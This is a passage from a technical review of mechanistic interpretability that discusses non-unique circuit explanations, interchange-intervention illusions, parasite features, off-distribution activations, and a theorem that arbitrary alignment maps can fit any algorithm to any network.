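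According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whether an explanation is unique depends on which interventions researchers test, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. If some explanation fits exactly, testing fewer interventions can only increase the number of explanations that fit. The paper recommends restricting the class of explanations when many predictive models fit the same data, as with probes, and using more varied interventions when several pathways in the network are each sufficient. Preferring simpler explanations would not help in the XOR example, because a and b are identical and the two single-unit matches are equally simple.

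### Inputs that never separate two variables

The choice of test inputs can hide a mistake that more swaps would not reveal. Suppose a network copies x₁ to h₁ and x₂ to h₂, and its output is Y = h₁, so x₂ has no effect on the output. A researcher tests the network only on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and proposes an algorithm that copies its single input to a variable V and then copies V to the answer.

The researcher wrongly matches the algorithm's input to x₂, and matches V to h₁. The algorithm gives the right answer on both test inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we put h₁ from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0), the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts, and the result of the reverse swap also matches the prediction. The algorithm therefore passes every test, although it makes x₂ the cause of the output. On the untested input (0, 1), it predicts 1, but the network outputs 0.

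Stating the condition x₁ = x₂ as part of the explanation would make all the predictions correct, and a defender of causal abstraction can argue that the researcher should have done so. Explanations limited to ordinary inputs are useful because networks often learn shortcuts that work on those inputs and fail on contrived ones. But the algorithm would still identify the wrong input as the cause, which would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how the network works, even on the inputs in the test.

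No finite set of inputs can guarantee that an algorithm will generalise, because someone could always build a network that follows the algorithm on all of them and does something else on one further input. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the network before they can extend an explanation to new inputs. In this example, though, one more input would have exposed the mistake.

Researchers need inputs on which the variables they want to distinguish take different values. Wang and colleagues chose such inputs when they tested whether attention heads pass on a repeated name or its position. If people in every city in a set of prompts spoke their country's main language, swaps between those prompts could not show whether a model had stored the country or the language.

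### Alternative circuits in language models

Researchers can find one circuit in a language model and then search for a second, although nobody can enumerate them all. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for a part of GPT-2 that performs the IOI task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two subnetworks have 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and both choose the right name 100% of the time. They share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections found in either one, which is close to the overlap expected by chance. The researchers also found 20 such subnetworks, and even one with only three connections, none of which was indispensable.

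They conclude that a task has many valid mechanisms within one model, but their results give some reason for caution. Deleting the first subnetwork lowers accuracy to 46%, even though about 93% of the second remains, along with the rest of GPT-2. The second subnetwork works alone, but it does not keep the model working when the first is missing. A search over so many connections may also assemble a subnetwork that can perform the task alone but does not perform it when the full model runs normally.

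Different circuits may also be different samples of one mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model sees A B C D and later A B C, and should predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but each worked about as well on the other groups of words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and activations could be swapped between groups. The same methods can detect distinct mechanisms, as they did in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports alternative circuits that are not functionally interchangeable.

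Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons in each of several cases. One question, put to three small models, was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changed the preferred answer from Scar to Simba. Such swaps worked for 28 of 32 model-question pairs. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

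A single mechanism could explain each of these 17 cases. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so if the right answer leads by 3 and each neuron lowers the lead by a little over 1, any three neurons together will change the answer. Consistent with this, separate subsets were much more common when the model was less confident (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13). However, Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

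### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Having several explanations is a problem only if they conflict. In the three-unit XOR network, c is the number of inputs that are 1. One algorithm might keep this number, and another might keep only whether both inputs are 1, which merges c = 0 and c = 1. Both are correct, but the first gives more detail. Constructive abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues describe it, permits such merging. Matching V to a, however, conflicts with matching V to b, because the two matches make opposite predictions when a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1.

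Many philosophers of science accept several explanations of the same thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises the search for a single true way to divide a network into parts, and argues that mechanisms at different levels are equally real. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to use the explanation for. These arguments justify accepting several descriptions when they are compatible or serve different purposes. They do not cover most of the cases that Méloux and colleagues counted, since that study held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed.

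Méloux and colleagues leave open whether a unique explanation is necessary, or even possible. In classical mechanics, they note, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but predict the same results. They also doubt that simplicity could decide between explanations, since it would be odd to dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more unit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that even someone who believes a network runs one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit when such evidence is missing.

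It seems better to report every explanation found that passes the tests than to report only one. Someone who wants to predict the network's behaviour on familiar inputs can use any of them. But if two explanations make different predictions about a new input or intervention, an experiment could rule one of them out, and readers who are shown only one explanation can't see which experiment to run.

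### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing among explanations by asking a narrower question: do two networks work in the same way? An implementation of an algorithm is any network that the algorithm correctly describes, under the kinds of match the researcher permits. They define two algorithms as equivalent if they have the same implementations. To allow for near-equivalence, they define the distance between algorithms A₁ and A₂ as

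d(A₁, A₂) = the greatest distance from any implementation of one algorithm to the nearest implementation of the other.

Their test, Congruity, does not require anyone to write down either algorithm:

1. Make a variant of the first network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Check whether the variant's activations are closer to those of the first network or the second. Closeness here means how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other.
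3. Do the same with a variant of the second network, and repeat many times.

If the networks share an algorithm, a variant should be closer to its own original only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If variants are always closer to their own originals, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. Transformers with the same algorithm had high scores. The average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are. On the IOI task, the average between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. Earlier studies had found different circuits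 in the two families.

They also prove that differences in activations limit how close the algorithms can be:

(D − e)/(L + 1) ≤ d(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + D + e′.

D is the distance between the two networks' activations, and e and e′ are error terms. L measures how strongly a change in a circuit can affect the activations. Each κ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same algorithm. A large D is therefore evidence that the algorithms differ. A small D is good evidence that they are equivalent only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small too. A vague algorithm has many dissimilar implementations, so its κ is large. The largest κ occurs when researchers permit every possible match, as in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues.

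Congruity still requires finding circuits, because researchers must know which components they can alter safely. For the IOI task, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits. If those circuits are not unique, the set of variants may depend on which circuit a researcher starts from.

### Changes of coordinates that preserve an explanation

Networks may also encode the same concept in different coordinates. For example, two models might each use a block of two coordinates for an object's position, one storing horizontal and vertical distance and the other storing distance and angle. Some methods can recover such blocks from data but not the coordinates inside them, a property called block identifiability. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) examines whether a causal explanation still holds under this ambiguity.

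They consider constructive abstractions built on these blocks, with interventions that always set whole blocks. Let T be any invertible change of coordinates. Their theorem states that T preserves every abstraction of this kind exactly when

T = σ ∘ D,

where D changes the coordinates within each block separately and σ only reorders coordinates. The researcher has to update the match between blocks and variables accordingly. The position example meets this condition, so the two models can share an explanation.

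Mixing blocks can break an explanation even if it loses no information. Let x₁ and x₂ be binary variables, and let the new coordinates be y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. We can still recover x₁ as y₁ XOR y₂, but it now depends on both coordinates. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, which does not fix y₁ to a constant. The translation between the two hierarchical equality circuits mixed variables in much the same way, since B₂ depended on both D₁ and D₂.

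The theorem concerns what is guaranteed for all abstractions, so a particular abstraction may still hold after mixing. For example, suppose the only variables of interest are x₁ XOR x₂ and x₃ XOR x₄. Replacing x₁ with x₁ XOR x₃ and x₂ with x₂ XOR x₃ changes neither of them, because x₃ cancels out of the first and the second contains neither x₁ nor x₂.

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the result with small autoencoders trained on artificial data. They edited a concept in one model and transferred the edit to four others, with a normalised output error of at most 0.012. They had excluded six more models that reconstructed the data poorly. The theorem also assumes that the researcher has the right blocks and a correct abstraction, so it does not rule out a conflicting explanation built on different blocks. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) addresses the earlier step of finding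 the high-level variables, and proves that under certain assumptions the data determine them up to trivial changes.

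## Successful interventions that misdescribe the network

A match between an algorithm and a network can be wrong even if it passes every swap test and no rival match does, because a swap may change the output through a route that the network does not use in ordinary runs. This can occur even when the map between them is linear, as with the rotations that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns.

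### A swap through a silent route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Only h₃ carries x to the output. "Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" calls h₁ causally disconnected, because h₁ equals x but has no outgoing weight. It calls h₂ dormant, because h₂ is 0 on every input but would affect the output if it changed.

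Suppose a researcher swaps the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between h₁ and h₂, from the source x = 1 into the base x = −1. The hidden state is (1, 0, 1) for the source and (−1, 0, −1) for the base. Their coordinates along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the swap adds √2 · v = (1, 1, 0) to the base. The new state is (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 − 1 = 1.

| Direction swapped | New state | Output |
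|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₂ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| v | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Swapping v has the same effect as swapping h₃ for every pair of inputs, so v has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect. Swapping v works because it takes the difference between the two inputs' values of h₁ and adds half of it to h₂, whose weight of 2 makes up for the halving.

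Many such combinations are possible in a transformer's MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on the rest of the model, though many of them still vary with the input. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find a misleading direction in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

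### The illusion in GPT-2

They tested this on GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads that signal the repeated name's position and the name mover heads that use this signal, but Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in the hidden activations of this MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The base and source prompts differed only in the order of the names, so a successful swap should make the model prefer the repeated name. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100% means the two names have equal logits, and anything higher means the model prefers the wrong name.

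| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

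Swapping all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the right answer, but swapping them along a single direction removed almost half of that answer's lead. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. For the residual stream direction, removing the part that the name movers' queries ignore made little difference. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

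The researchers tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting does not explain the result. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore no evidence that the MLP learned to represent the names' positions.

If swapping one direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, that is a warning sign of an illusion but not proof. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. Comparing effect sizes therefore does not show whether the swapped direction is the one that encodes the variable.

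Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, DAS found directions in MLPs that could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, and swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to intervening on one such direction. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found causal tracing to be such a poor predictor of where editing will succeed.

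### Whether using a silent direction is a mistake

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as discoveries about distributed representations. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so even a correct direction will usually have a disconnected part that lies along them.

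Wu and colleagues apply the removal test to h₃, the direction that everyone agrees is correct in the copying network. Changing the hidden state does not affect the output if 2h₂ + h₃ stays the same, as it does along (0, −1, 2). Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that lies in such directions leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they swap along this remainder, only 20% of the effect is left. With x = 1 as the source and x = −1 as the base, the output would be −0.6 instead of 1, so h₃ would count as illusory under this test.

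This figure depends on the length of the remainder. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and if we rescale the remainder to that length, the output is 1 and h₃ passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the calculation gives the opposite result. However, v also passes after rescaling, because the network has only one output and removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The removal test therefore cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, although it did in GPT-2. The reply's more general point still holds, since most of h₃'s direction is disconnected.

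Wu and colleagues also argue that the network really does contain a second copy of x. Let p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₂ − h₁)/√2. In these coordinates,

y = √2·p + √2·q + h₃ = x − x + x.

The coordinate along v, p, carries a copy of x to the output, and q cancels it. Swapping the value along v changes p but not q, so the cancellation fails. Both sets of coordinates describe the same network exactly, and there is no linear-algebraic reason to prefer either.

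Makelov and colleagues had already discussed this reading. They think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost perfectly in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, and their result with random weights supports this view. They also argue that the components of a real transformer limit the choice of coordinates. A researcher would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream to make the MLP direction look like the natural one, even though attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

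The reply is more persuasive about the experiments. Researchers would not normally claim that the MLP encodes the names' positions if a swap there made the model predict the other name in 4.2% of cases. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so DAS with its usual metric identified the right location. They also criticise the factual recall experiment for training and testing each direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, and probably would not work for other facts.

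They also object to the logit measure, because lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. But GPT-2 is usually far more confident. Its average logit difference of 3.5 corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and reducing that difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

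Part of the disagreement is about what counts as intervening on a variable. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, distinguish the interventions in a causal model from the actions people take in the world. The model makes testable predictions only after someone specifies which actions correspond to which interventions. Counting an action as an intervention on a variable only when it has the predicted effect would be circular, because no result could then contradict the model. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse several non-circular alternatives.

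In the copying network, if we treat any change along v, with everything perpendicular held fixed, as setting a variable, then that variable is a cause of y, because changing it changes y. But to learn how x affects y in ordinary runs, we should also swap h₁ and h₂ together. The output then stays at −1, so the two units jointly have no indirect effect, although the direction v inside them appears to carry the whole effect. Deleting both units would not change the output for any input. We can therefore use v to control the network, but it is a poor explanation of how the network copies x.

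### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure that does not need a dormant direction. They imagine a language model that correctly uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones, then add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. Even so, a linear map can make it seem that the subject's gender determines the number of the verb, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

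To see how, let g be the activation of the new neuron, and let n be a coordinate that makes the verb singular at −1 and plural at +1. The state (g, n) is (−1, −1) for "the man", (1, −1) for "the woman" and (1, 1) for "the women". Now take the new coordinates

z₁ = g and z₂ = n − g.

The new coordinates lose no information, since g = z₁ and n = z₁ + z₂. For "the man", they are (−1, 0). Replacing z₁ with its value for "the woman" gives (1, 0), so g = 1 and n = 1, and the model now prefers "are". The swap holds n − g fixed, so changing g changes n by the same amount. The reverse swap gives g = −1 and n = −3, and the verb is singular, as the false algorithm predicts.

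Sutter and colleagues define discriminative and steering directions for a feature that is either 0 or 1. Along a discriminative direction, the activation's coordinate is above a threshold δ_disc whenever the feature is 1, and below −δ_disc whenever it is 0. Along a steering direction, a coordinate above δ_steer produces the output that the algorithm gives for 1, and a coordinate below −δ_steer produces the output for 0. The feature that a map identifies is a parasite feature if it combines a discriminative direction with a causally independent steering direction, so that swapping this feature makes the network appear to implement the algorithm.

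The weak point of the definition is the term "causally independent", which Sutter and colleagues define only informally. They suggest that two directions are independent if they concern unrelated properties of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, or if moving along one does not change how the other affects the output. They consider either condition sufficient in general, but neither is necessary.

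They prove that an invertible linear map can always join the two directions if the directions do not lie on the same line and

gap/spread > (max + δ_steer)/(2δ_disc).

The gap is the smallest distance between any ordinary activation and a steering threshold. The spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class. The maximum is the largest size of any ordinary coordinate along the steering direction. The map has to amplify differences between classes enough to change the output, without amplifying differences within a class so much that they change it too.

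Suppose that g is always less than 0.1 from −1 or +1, that n is −1 for every prompt, and that δ_steer is 0.5. Then δ_disc is 0.9, the gap is 0.5, the spread is at most 0.2 and the maximum is 1. The left side is at least 2.5 and the right side is about 0.83, so a suitable map exists. The condition does not test whether the model ever uses gender to choose a verb.

A rotation has less freedom because it measures the difference and moves the activation along the same direction, and it cannot amplify that difference. In the example, swapping along the direction halfway between g and n would change "the man" from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), only the midpoint between singular and plural. If the neuron's values were −3 and +3, the same swap would give n = 2 and make the verb plural. The corresponding theorem for rotations therefore requires δ_disc to exceed max + δ_steer, and also limits how much activations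 vary within a class.

### Gender, carrying and sentiment

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in trained models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible linear map to only the first two coordinates. They then swapped the first coordinate.

For the agreement task, such a map was trained on Pythia-1B to make the verb singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one. All the subjects were singular, so a competent model would use a singular verb in every case. The map still gave strong control over the verb in new sentences, more than a rotation did.

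They repeated the experiment on two other models, scoring each swap by the logarithm of the factor by which it changed the odds in favour of the intended verb form. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best score was 2.83 for the extended map and 2.03 for a rotation, which means the swaps multiplied the odds by about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation did just as well as the extended map, with a best score of 2.53 against 2.46. Restricting DAS to rotations therefore does not reliably prevent it from finding features that make no sense.

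The second task involves a plausible hypothesis, unlike the idea that gender controls verb number. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy, and the benchmark *MIB* suggests that it might compute a carry. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the zero carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the extended map succeeded on new problems at several layers. A researcher could easily have concluded that the model carries the one and that rotations were too simple to reveal it.

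The researchers then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by other amounts. For every number from 1 to 9, they found a map that worked in at least 96.6% of cases. A carry in the units column adds ten, so a map that makes it add seven cannot be evidence that the model uses the school method of addition, and the map that makes it add ten is no better evidence. A more flexible map might likewise have raised Dalton's low score for the carry in Olmo without showing that the model carries.

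In a third task, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the subject's topic control the answer, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On new sentences, swaps between the topics multiplied the odds of the intended answer over the other by about 37, although the adjectives stayed the same.

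### Checking for a parasite

Because a high IIA cannot rule out a parasite, Sutter and colleagues also examined the plane of the first two coordinates of their maps. They moved test prompts to points across this plane and recorded how the output changed. For a genuine feature, such as the subject's number in ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural prompts in the region that produces plural verbs.

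In the plane for the carry, by contrast, problems with and without a carry formed separate clusters along one diagonal, but the answer changed only along the other. Both clusters lay in a region where the intervention did not change the answer, so moving a problem without a carry to where problems with a carry normally lie did not add ten. The same check reveals the problem with the gender example, since swapping g and n together from "the woman" into "the man" leaves the verb singular.

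They also removed the plane's two dimensions from the activations. Llama's accuracy was then 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The model evidently does not need these dimensions to add, but the test is not conclusive because other components may have compensated, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. The test cannot be run on the agreement task, because the model never shows the false behaviour that the removal would have to disrupt.

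Training maps on absurd hypotheses, as the researchers did with "carry the seven", is an especially useful check because it requires no knowledge of the true algorithm. If a method fits the absurd hypothesis as well as the serious one, its success on the serious one is weak evidence that the hypothesis is true. The serious hypothesis could still be true, since Llama might represent a carry non-linearly or somewhere else.

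Sutter and colleagues regard the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues as a special case of a parasite feature. A parasite does not need a null space, because its discriminative direction may encode something the model uses for other tasks. Its steering direction need not be dormant either, since verb number varies constantly in ordinary text. The argument that good representations often overlap with null spaces therefore does not defend a parasite. These cases also weaken the suggestion that high accuracy would have prevented the original mistake, because the false carry is highly accurate on new problems.

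### Activations that no input produces

A swap can also mislead by putting the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. In the copying network, every natural state has the form (x, 0, x), so swapping v produces an off-distribution activation, (0, 1, −1). But swapping h₃, the correct direction, also produces one, (−1, 0, 1). The misleading swap lands closer to the nearest natural state, at a distance of about 1.22 compared with 1.41 for the correct one, so distance alone does not show which swap to distrust.

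Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that activations outside the natural distribution are almost unavoidable when intervening on a network. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoid this problem.

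They also measured the effect in language models for three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. They mainly used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that points in one set must move to turn it into the other. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

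Grant and colleagues consider the difference harmless to many claims if later computations ignore it. They define the behavioural null space of a function ψ over a set of activations X as all changes u for which ψ(x + u) = ψ(x) for every x in X. The odd value of h₁ after swapping h₃ is harmless in this sense because h₁ has no outgoing weight. Similarly, if a coordinate affects the output only through its sign, replacing 5 with 2 may create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the behaviour stays the same. A change that is harmless to a claim about the final output can still undermine a claim about an intermediate step.

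The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention. One of their examples is a network with the unit

u = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

which is 0 for every natural input. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of u and two other units is positive, and otherwise to class B. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B state.

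Both states switch to class A, as the researcher hoped. But the first becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which u is 0.5 and the other two units are 0. It switches entirely because of u, which never responds to real examples of class A. The second state switches through one of the ordinary units, a mechanism the network normally uses.

The change can also have effects that the test does not reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal from elsewhere. In ordinary runs, the signal must exceed 1.25 to produce class C. After the intervention activates u in the first state, a signal above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would see the expected class A every time. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far interventions move activations outside the null space and testing the interventions in varied contexts.

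To keep altered activations closer to natural ones, they add a penalty to the DAS training objective, which Grant had introduced earlier. For each swap, they collect natural activations in which the algorithm's variables have the values that the swap is supposed to produce. The average of these activations, h_CL, serves as a target for the swapped activation ĥ:

L = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL).

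On the price comparison task that Wu and colleagues had studied with Boundless DAS, a penalty with a small weight moved the swapped activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the IIA.

They then modified the penalty to compare only the subspaces assigned to the algorithm's variables, and used it without the usual DAS objective. They tested this version on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise, which a small network sorted into ten classes. The earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions was 0.007 and the IIA was 0.9988, compared with 0.032 and 0.997 for ordinary DAS. The learned directions also transferred better between a group of closely spaced classes and a group of widely spaced ones. Across 30 training runs, runs with larger distances tended to have lower IIA on the classes left out of training.

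These results come from a simple artificial task, and the penalty does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller distances make hidden pathways less likely but do not rule them out. Parasite features are particularly difficult because they may move an activation to a state the model reaches naturally from other inputs. In the gender example, swapping z₁ from "the woman" into "the man" gives (1, 1), which is exactly the natural state for "the women".

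The original penalty could still detect this parasite because the penalty's target depends on the proposed algorithm. All the subjects in the task are singular, so the target for a feminine subject is (1, −1), which is a distance of 2 from (1, 1). The modified penalty would miss the parasite because it compares only z₁, which the swap has already set to the target value of 1. It would miss the misleading direction v in the copying network for the same reason.

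## The proof that any algorithm can be fitted to any network

Parasite features show that a linear map can fit a false algorithm to particular networks. A year earlier, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a result for alignment maps that can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, such maps can fit every algorithm that solves a task to every network that solves it.

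### What the theorem states

An alignment map φ re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. In DAS, φ is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. The theorem allows any function on each layer that can be undone exactly, as long as it does not mix layers. A swap of a variable V works as in DAS, with φ in place of the rotation:

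h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_b), with V's coordinates taken from φ(h_s)).

The theorem concerns what Sutter and colleagues call an input-restricted distributed abstraction. An algorithm is such an abstraction of a network if there is a φ, with separate coordinates for each variable, for which the network and the algorithm agree after every swap. This includes swaps of several variables at once, and swaps whose values come from runs that already contain a swap. "Input-restricted" means that every swapped value must come from running the network on some input and can't be chosen arbitrarily. This is a weaker requirement than Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction, but it is the one that interchange interventions test.

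Theorem 1 states that any algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network if the following hold:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could list them one after another, even if the list never ended.
2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some activation makes the later layers rank it strictly first.
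4. The network is large enough. Each variable can have its own neuron, in layers that follow the algorithm's order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
5. The network solves the task on every input.

"Any algorithm" means any that gives the task's correct answers. If a network checks whether a list contains each number once, the theorem applies to both a sorting procedure and a counting procedure, but not to a procedure for adding numbers.

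### How plausible the assumptions are

Text satisfies the first assumption, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of each length. Digital images satisfy it too. A network that takes arbitrary real numbers as inputs does not, and strictly speaking this includes the equality network in the paper's experiments. The exception matters little in practice, because computers store numbers with limited precision. Limited precision also makes the number of possible activation states finite, but a layer of 512 activations with 16 bits each still has 2⁸¹⁹² of them.

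The second assumption looks doubtful at first, since ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero and a narrow layer can squeeze different inputs together. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with randomly chosen weights keeps all inputs apart in every layer with probability one, if the weights and activations are exact real numbers. The argument for an MLP block gives the idea. Suppose two different vectors enter the block, which adds its output to each of them. If the two outputs are equal, the sums still differ. If the outputs differ, some hidden unit has a value p for one input and a different value q for the other. For the sums to coincide, the weight w on that unit would have to satisfy

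w(p − q) = c, or w = c/(p − q),

where c depends only on the inputs and the other weights. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of hitting exactly that number. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that any pair collides is still zero.

This result covers untrained transformers and the activations at all token positions together. Sutter and colleagues conjectured that the last position alone would also be enough to tell inputs apart. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, 2025) proved this for transformers with smooth activation functions, and showed that it still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps. They also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six language models and found no two prompts with the same last-token activations. Two prompts can still produce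 the same activations if someone rounds the weights or activations coarsely, or gives two tokens identical embeddings.

The third assumption can fail because of the softmax bottleneck, which occurs when a model has fewer dimensions than tokens. Suppose the last layer has a single activation h, and three tokens receive the scores −h, 0 and h. The second token can never have the highest score outright, because one of the others scores higher whenever h is not zero. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such unreachable tokens are rare in real language models. Their proof needs only one activation per answer, and many test tasks have just two answers. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the architecture. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that blocks with layer normalisation at their input can almost always reach every output,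 while plain MLPs with ReLU or GeLU units are not guaranteed to.

Large networks easily meet the fourth assumption for the small algorithms that researchers usually test. The equality algorithm with variables B₁ and B₂ needs only one hidden layer of three units. An algorithm with ten intermediate steps in sequence needs at least ten hidden layers.

The fifth assumption is the strictest, because few language models answer every input correctly. Sutter and colleagues defend it by arguing that nobody would look for a task's algorithm in a network that can't do the task. The assumption is necessary for the proof because the network and the algorithm must also agree when the researcher swaps nothing, in which case φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network gives its own answer. A researcher can meet the assumption by restricting the claim to inputs that the network gets right, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues did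 with BERT.

### The proof

Suppose first that a single layer holds all the algorithm's intermediate variables.

1. Assign one coordinate to each variable, and leave at least one coordinate over. The fourth assumption guarantees enough room.
2. Define φ on the activations that inputs produce, so that no two of them share a value in any coordinate. This is possible because these activations are countable and the real numbers are not. Every single coordinate now identifies the input, since different inputs have different activations.
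3. To find a variable's value, look up which input its coordinate identifies and compute what the algorithm's variable would be on that input.
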